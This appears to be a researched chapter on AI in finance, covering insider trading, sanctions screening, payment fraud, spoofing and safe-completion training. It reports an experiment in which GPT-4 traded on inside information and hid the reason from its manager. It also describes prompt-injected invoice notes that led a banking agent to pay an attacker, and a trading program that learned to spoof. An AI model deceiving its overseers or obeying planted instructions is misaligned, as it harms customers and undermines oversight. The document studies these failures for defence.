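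The banker's employer has better evidence. Banks keep a *restricted list* of companies whose shares their staff may not trade or recommend, often because the bank has confidential information about them. A bank's own assistant could check this list before giving advice, but a public chatbot can't. Banks keep the list confidential because a new name on it can be a sign of a coming deal. Even inside the bank, it is safer for separate software to check the list and send the model only a yes or no on whether it may answer.

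A restricted list may also be too short to cover *shadow trading*, in which someone uses confidential news about one company to trade shares in a related one. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) is about this practice.

An assistant can also give inside information to someone who never asked for it. In an example from *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025), a bank's assistant tells sales and trading staff how heavily customers have been trading a company's shares, then adds that the bank's merger team expects the sale of that company to be signed off the following week. The paper proposes restricting what the assistant can retrieve for each department, using the barriers that already separate the bank's staff, so that the model doesn't have to judge what is public.

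In the best-known experiment on insider trading by a model, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio in 2023 and sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. The researchers had told GPT-4 that the tip was inside information, so the experiment tested whether it would follow a rule it knew applied, rather than how it would act without that knowledge. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

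Like the harmful chemistry questions, some newer tests leave out innocent-looking requests, such as one based on a share tip of unknown origin. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinSafetyBench*, collected 1,881 requests for help with financial crime or misconduct, and kept only those that one of their test models had refused. Unsurprisingly, general-purpose models refused nearly all of them in their original wording. The grading instructions for one task in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) treat refusal as the only correct answer.

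### Matching names to sanctions lists

Governments publish lists of the people and organisations that banks may not serve, so a model with a search tool can easily get them. It is harder to tell whether a customer is the person on the list. The lists also leave out some companies that banks must refuse. Under US rules, these include any company that is at least half owned by sanctioned people.

Screening software gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has a public search tool that works this way. According to the *Sanctions List Search Tool* help page, a minimum score of 100 returns only exact matches, while 50 returns every name the tool rates at least 50% similar. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold and leaves users to choose one based on their assessment of risk.

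Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, test scores for how closely two names match and treat thresholds from 80 to 95 as realistic. One score is based on how many single-character changes turn one name into the other. Their test names include "NPC International", the same company written as "N.P.C. Int'l", and a different company, "NVC International". Changing NPC to NVC takes one change in 17 characters, for a score of 94. Abbreviating the full name takes 12 changes, for a score of 29. With a threshold of 85, a search for NPC International would therefore flag the wrong company and miss the right one.

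Software can fix this example by expanding common abbreviations first. Names transliterated from another alphabet are harder to match because they can have many legitimate spellings. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested this with 12,200 invented bank customer records. In 1,200 of them, the customer represented a person on the UK or EU sanctions lists, and some of these names were respelled as a Turkish bank might record them. "Abd al-Rahman", for example, became "Abdurrahman". The stricter screen flagged names that scored at least 85. The looser one also flagged names with similar embeddings.

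| Result | Stricter screen | Looser screen |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people found under their exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed people found under a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |
| Listed people found under a Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| All listed people found | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Innocent customers flagged, per 1,000 customers screened | 135.5 | 176.6 |

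The looser screen found 22 more listed people and flagged about 500 more innocent customers, or roughly 23 for each extra listed person. These figures don't apply directly to a real bank. Far fewer of its customers would be on a list, but Huyut also gave many of the innocent customers names that resembled listed ones, which produced extra false alarms.

A false alarm at this stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, because bank staff next compare details such as dates of birth. In Huyut's test, a simple rule cleared customers whose birth dates clearly conflicted with the list. It cut the number of innocent customers sent for further investigation from 135.5 to 24.4 per 1,000. The rule cleared none of the listed people that the stricter screen had found, excluding 21 listed people whose test records contained an error.

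Three language models did the same job and sent on only 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000, but wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 of the 1,097 listed people. In these errors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly treated small date errors as real conflicts, despite instructions not to. Gemma 4 31B often took spelling and word-order variants for different names. Qwen3.8 Flash Next usually assessed the name and date correctly but cleared the person anyway. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule for the dates and a model only for the names, but did not test this combination.

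Allen and Hatfield's results were more favourable to language models. On average, the larger models in their test produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches. But Allen and Hatfield tested only organisation names and street addresses from ten countries, and left out personal names because of their many possible spellings.

The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than conventional matching. Sending them only the uncertain pairs cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy. But a model that checks alerts can't find a listed person the first screen missed, and in Huyut's test that screen missed 31% of the people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names.

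From July 2027, EU rules will require meaningful human involvement when banks use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. Huyut argues that human reviewers should check a sample of the alerts a model has cleared, since investigators already see the ones it passes on.

### Checking the payee

An account number on an invoice may belong to the supplier or to a fraudster. The bank that holds the account knows whose name it is in. Since 2020, the UK's Confirmation of Payee service has compared the name a payer enters with the name on the account and reported a match, a close match or no match. Euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. An agent that pays through a bank could use the result, but a chatbot that only drafts the payment instruction usually can't.

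The check works best when a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice but leaves the supplier's name. It doesn't help if the account is in the name the payer expects, as when a fake shop has a bank account under its own name. It also doesn't detect a genuine supplier that overcharges or bills twice. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that identity checks can't catch a fraud committed by the authorised party.

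It is also hard to measure how much fraud a name check prevents. Banks add other protections at the same time, and fraudsters can switch to scams that pass the check, so a fall in invoice fraud may overstate the benefit.

An agent can pay the wrong person even when the right name is in its records. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a test in which a banking assistant had to pay a registered invoice from Contoso Ltd. An attacker had hidden instructions in a note on the invoice. In one run, the assistant retrieved the invoice, which named Contoso as the vendor, and then chose "Alice" as the payee. Ordinary software could have compared the two names and stopped the payment. But according to *APort Vault* (2026), nearly all published tests measure whether the model declines to request a transfer, not whether software outside the model blocks it.

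In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested agents that handle customers' requests at a simulated bank. The agents could look up accounts, change contact details and move money. Simulated callers tried to defraud the bank or its customers in 107 scenarios, and the agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the scenarios safely.

| Type of fraud | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
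|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine customer tricked into making a payment | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Account used to pass on other people's money | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All scenarios | 69 of 107 | 62 of 107 | 57 of 107 | 53 of 107 |

In the first type, verifying the caller's identity doesn't help, because the caller is the real customer. The agent has to notice that someone else has deceived the customer. In other scenarios, the decisive fact comes out in conversation. For example, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally acceptable, but not after the customer admits that the money is somebody else's payroll.

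For these results, the researchers gave the agents the bank's relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to search 698 documents for the rules itself, the share of scenarios it handled safely fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

An agent could fail a scenario without losing any money, for instance by giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a human. Pai and Xian ran each scenario once and had another language model grade the conversations. They included no honest customers, so the results don't measure how many legitimate payments these agents would have blocked.

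### Orders and cancellations

In *spoofing*, a trader places large orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. Once other traders react and the price moves, the trader cancels those orders and makes a real trade at the better price. US law on futures trading defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The EU's test depends less on intent and covers orders likely to give a misleading signal, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

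Exchanges and brokers hold complete order histories, and a broker could give its own model access to them. But honest traders cancel orders too. A *market maker*, which offers to buy and sell at the same time, constantly replaces its offers as prices change. So investigators have to infer intent from trading patterns and other evidence, such as messages.

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, show how such an inference can go wrong. One of their rules raises an alert when a trader places an unusually large order near the best price, trades in the opposite direction, and cancels the large order within three minutes with less than 10% of it filled. They say their rules "do not estimate intent". A computer search found ways to avoid every alert by splitting up the orders. A detector trained on data caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tested, but also flagged 15% of a large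 market maker's legitimate sessions. As with web addresses, most alerts would be false if manipulation were rare.

They also gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate trading tasks. Neither model set off the spoofing rules. But when Sonnet acted as a market maker with no controls, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, which can make a market look busier than it is. Adding a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. The self-trading stopped entirely when software rejected such orders before they reached the market, regardless of why Sonnet had placed them, and other restrictions were added. Those other restrictions cut Sonnet's completed trades by about 15%.

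Intent is even harder to establish when the trader is an AI. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a trading program, trained only to maximise profit, learned to spoof on its own. Its owner's instructions would have contained no evidence of a plan to manipulate the market.

Language models that monitor trading can also rely on the wrong evidence. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, to identify manipulation in 900 simulated trading records. Some traders' names gave away their roles. When the researchers replaced these with neutral names, the models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Some errors may have occurred because the correct answer could depend on details the models didn't receive, such as when a trading period ended.

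In a second test, the models judged whether orders broke the simulated market's rules. Claude Fable accepted more forbidden orders when it could read the trader's explanation, though an explicit instruction to check the order reduced these errors.

### Who answers for an agent's payment

A customer may have approved a payment agent but not a particular payment it makes. The bank may be able to see how much the agent spent without knowing what the customer allowed it to spend. Panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a customer had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

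RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, gives the example of a small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text containing new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. UK banks must normally refund payments the customer didn't authorise, but the bank could argue that the owner authorised this one by giving the agent permission to pay invoices.

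A separate UK scheme refunds victims who were tricked into authorising a payment. To trigger a refund, the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the rules don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only the software. The business might therefore have neither form of protection.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that in the United States an AI agent can't be legally responsible for a loss, so a person or company has to bear it. California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift such losses to customers who let agents use their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). FINRA, the industry regulator for brokers, said in 2024 that its existing rules also apply when firms use generative AI.

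More precise permissions would settle some of these disputes in advance. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from broader permission to choose whom to pay. If the business owner had registered the narrower permission with the bank, the bank's software could have rejected the fraudulent invoice because the account details were new.

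## Hedged answers: less detail, conditions and warnings

A chatbot that can't see a tester's contract or a bank's records can still give part of an answer. OpenAI has trained its models to do this since GPT-5, released in August 2025. Simpler hedges include leaving a blank where a web address would go or adding a one-line warning.

### Safe-completion training

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the user's intent seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was worded a little more suspiciously.

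OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a request that could come from someone preparing a Fourth of July display or someone building explosives. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures. It referred the user to manufacturers' data, safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered a template for the calculation with the numbers left out.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers written by a model that had OpenAI's safety policy in front of it. Each example uses one of three response modes:

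- *Direct answer*: the request is harmless, so the model answers it in full.
- *Safe completion*: the content is restricted but not banned, so the model gives general guidance without operational detail.
- *Refusal with redirection*: the model can't safely help even in part, so it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

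reward = h × s

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering something safer. Some invented scores show why a partial answer can win:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

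Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The main test is now whether an answer would make harm substantially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods when a user asks how thieves steal cars. If the user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model still refuses, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

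### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts about sensitive subjects, and each model answered each prompt four times. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training (the controlled pair) and two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the production pair). The production models differed in many other ways too, so the controlled pair gives cleaner evidence about the method.

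An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe under OpenAI's policy and rated answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The helpfulness results cover only the safe answers. The table compares the model given safe-completion training with the refusal-trained one.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, production pair | Helpfulness, production pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
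| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

Much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts may come from more informative refusals rather than more help for criminals. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with suitable alternatives can score 3.

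The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

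### Outside tests of partial answers

Independent researchers have found that leaving out detail is a less reliable safeguard. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. An AI grader judged 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. For example, a model asked how to get past a bank's fraud checks might explain how customers can recognise fraud.

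This doesn't show that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous, because models may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests. But an overview without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a useful weak point.

Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues tried five versions of each dual-use request. On average, models answered all five versions safely for 53% of requests, all five unsafely for 21%, and some of each for the rest. When the researchers later showed GPT-5.4 the requests it had answered unsafely, it often correctly classified them as needing a limited answer or a refusal.

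Models that also process images rarely gave safe completions in *DUAL-Bench* (2025). The GPT-5 family had the highest rate, averaging 7.9%.

People seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people played honest or malicious users and rated a chatbot's responses. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. However, these answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, so an honest user could mistake one for complete advice. GPT-5's fireworks answer avoided this problem by stating what it was withholding.

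### Changes in 2026

OpenAI now uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure in tests of difficult requests. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also judges what agents do, since an agent can take a harmful action and then write a harmless reply. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across these tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

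OpenAI has begun to consider the user as well as the answer. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk, and these limits cover a broader range of dual-use requests. How much detail a user gets can therefore depend on evidence about the account, and that evidence may be wrong.

OpenAI has used weaker models as a fallback, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could obstruct honest users, and it let those users retry their requests on less capable models.

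*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) produces similar behaviour without retraining the model. It adjusts internal activations while the model writes, so that an answer begins as a refusal and moves towards safe alternatives. In tests on two small open models, this made responses to harmful requests more constructive while preserving performance on harmless ones.

### When less detail doesn't help

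Giving less detail works best when the danger grows with the detail. A general account of how fireworks ignite is much less useful to a bomb-maker than a tested design, and it may be enough for a curious student.

Giving less detail doesn't help when all the harm comes from one web address. A one-sentence answer that sends someone to a fake bank login page is as dangerous as a long one. Shortening a script or removing its explanations also leaves the risk unchanged if the script still contains the malicious address.

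Safe-completion training can't teach a model to recognise such an address unless something in the text identifies it as one, because the models that score helpfulness and safety receive only the request and the answer.

Leaving out detail can also make an answer little better than a refusal for experts who need that detail. A licensed fireworks technician already knows the general principles, and a penetration tester may need a working exploit to confirm a flaw.

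### Leaving the address blank

If only the address is in doubt, the model can leave it out and keep everything else. The user then has to find the address, which takes time and may lead them to the same scam.

Take the 1,000 trading scripts again. Suppose that a blank costs each of the 960 users who would have received a good address 0.3, where a false refusal costs 1. Suppose also that 4 of the other 40 users still find a malicious address, at a cost of 100 each. The total is:

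960 × 0.3 + 4 × 100 = 688

This is less than the roughly 860 for looking up every address, but well above the 181 for blocking the odd-looking addresses and looking up the rest.

All these figures are assumptions, and fairly small changes would reverse the order. The lookup would cause a smaller loss than the blank if the blank caused each honest user a loss of more than about 0.48, if 6 of the 40 users found a malicious address instead of 4, or if the lookup caught more than about 84% of malicious addresses instead of the assumed 80%. Real services catch far fewer new scams than that, which favours the blank.

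On the other hand, 4 in 40 may be too optimistic. The thieves behind the fake Solana service had filled the web with pages promoting it, so a user who searched for the missing address could easily have found the thieves' address. But people can also find a malicious address after a refusal. If 4 of the 40 did so, the total for refusing everyone would rise from 960 to 1,360.

The best choice also depends on the share of addresses that are malicious, p. With the same assumptions, leaving a blank causes an average loss of (1 − p) × 0.3 + p × 0.1 × 100 per script, because one in ten users who would have received a malicious address finds one anyway. If the only options are giving the address, leaving a blank and refusing, the blank has the lowest average loss when p is between about 0.3% and 6.5%. Giving the address is better below that range and refusing is better above it, assuming again that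 refused users don't find a malicious address elsewhere.

A blank in an answer stops protecting the user once it is filled. In 2024, the trader used the next message to ask ChatGPT for the missing part. An AI agent might fill the blank itself, using the same search results or guesswork that made the address doubtful.

### Official sources and conditions

When a model leaves an address blank, it can make the answer safer by telling the user where to find it. For a bank, this could be the back of a payment card or the bank's own app, neither of which a fraudster can change by publishing web pages. Describing the source is safer than writing its address from memory, because models sometimes get even the addresses of login pages wrong.

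This advice works only if an official source exists. Pump.fun had no official trading API, so the useful answer was to tell the trader that. A blank labelled "official API address" would have sent them looking for something that didn't exist.

A condition such as "only if you own this system" can help someone who didn't realise that testing a website requires permission. But an intruder can ignore the condition and use any working exploit that follows it.

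Conditions work better when the advice that follows is safe for anyone. In part of its fireworks answer, GPT-5 told people working on a permitted, professional display to consult the relevant standards and use certified equipment, advice that would give a bomb-maker little help.

### Asking a question

A question can help an innocent user notice something they missed. Asking "Did this address come from the company's own documentation?" might have prompted the trader to check. The trader wanted to avoid theft, so they had good reason to answer honestly and to stop if they weren't sure.

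Asking users whether they have permission is less useful if they may be lying, because a liar can give the same answer as an honest person. Suppose 4% of the people asking for help with an attack are intruders and the rest are honest testers. If 99% of the testers and 95% of the intruders say they have permission, a "yes" lowers the chance that the user is an intruder only from 4% to about 3.8%.

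Explanations do help honest people get answers. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. The models' first answers supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information that the simulated users needed. After the users clarified their purpose, the range was 37.0% to 75.2%. Objecting to a refusal without explaining the purpose made the next answer less useful.

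The clarifications also made harmful answers more common. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.9% of first answers were harmful, and 12.2% of the longer conversations contained at least one harmful answer. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 9.4% and 65.0%. Part of the increase is because longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake. A liar could type the same explanations, but the test didn't measure how often that would work, because all the simulated users were honest.

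Training can also discourage a model from asking questions. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, found that a reward for short conversations made its model less likely to ask for clarification in risky cases. The paper kept a small reward for brevity but gave safety much more weight. When safety and the penalty for needless refusals had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers.

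### Do people heed warnings?

Many people heed web browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported on more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's.

They were less cautious about warnings that a site's security certificate was invalid. Firefox users continued past a third of these, while Chrome users continued past as many as 70.2%, according to Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*. The warnings' design may explain some of the difference. TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings* reports that Chrome's warning took one click to dismiss, whereas Firefox's took three and used sterner language. The two browsers may also have attracted different kinds of users.

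Browser makers have since improved their warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. It notes that better designs had led more people to heed warnings, but that earlier research suggested many still didn't understand them.

A browser's phishing warning is about one address, and it blocks the page until the user decides whether to continue. A standard caution under every answer is much easier to ignore because it doesn't show which answers are dangerous.

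General warnings about AI have had little effect on behaviour in experiments so far. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as likely to think they had been in the right and about as willing to repair the relationship. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect.

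The experiment can't rule out small effects on behaviour. Advice about a quarrel is also very different from advice about a suspicious web address, because a person can check who owns the address but has no comparable way to check whether they were right in the quarrel.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a student's exploratory survey, was much smaller and measured what its 52 participants said about disclaimers rather than what they did. It found no significant difference between disclaimers in different positions. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. But people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for people who saw one at the top, so the ratings may not have measured influence at all.
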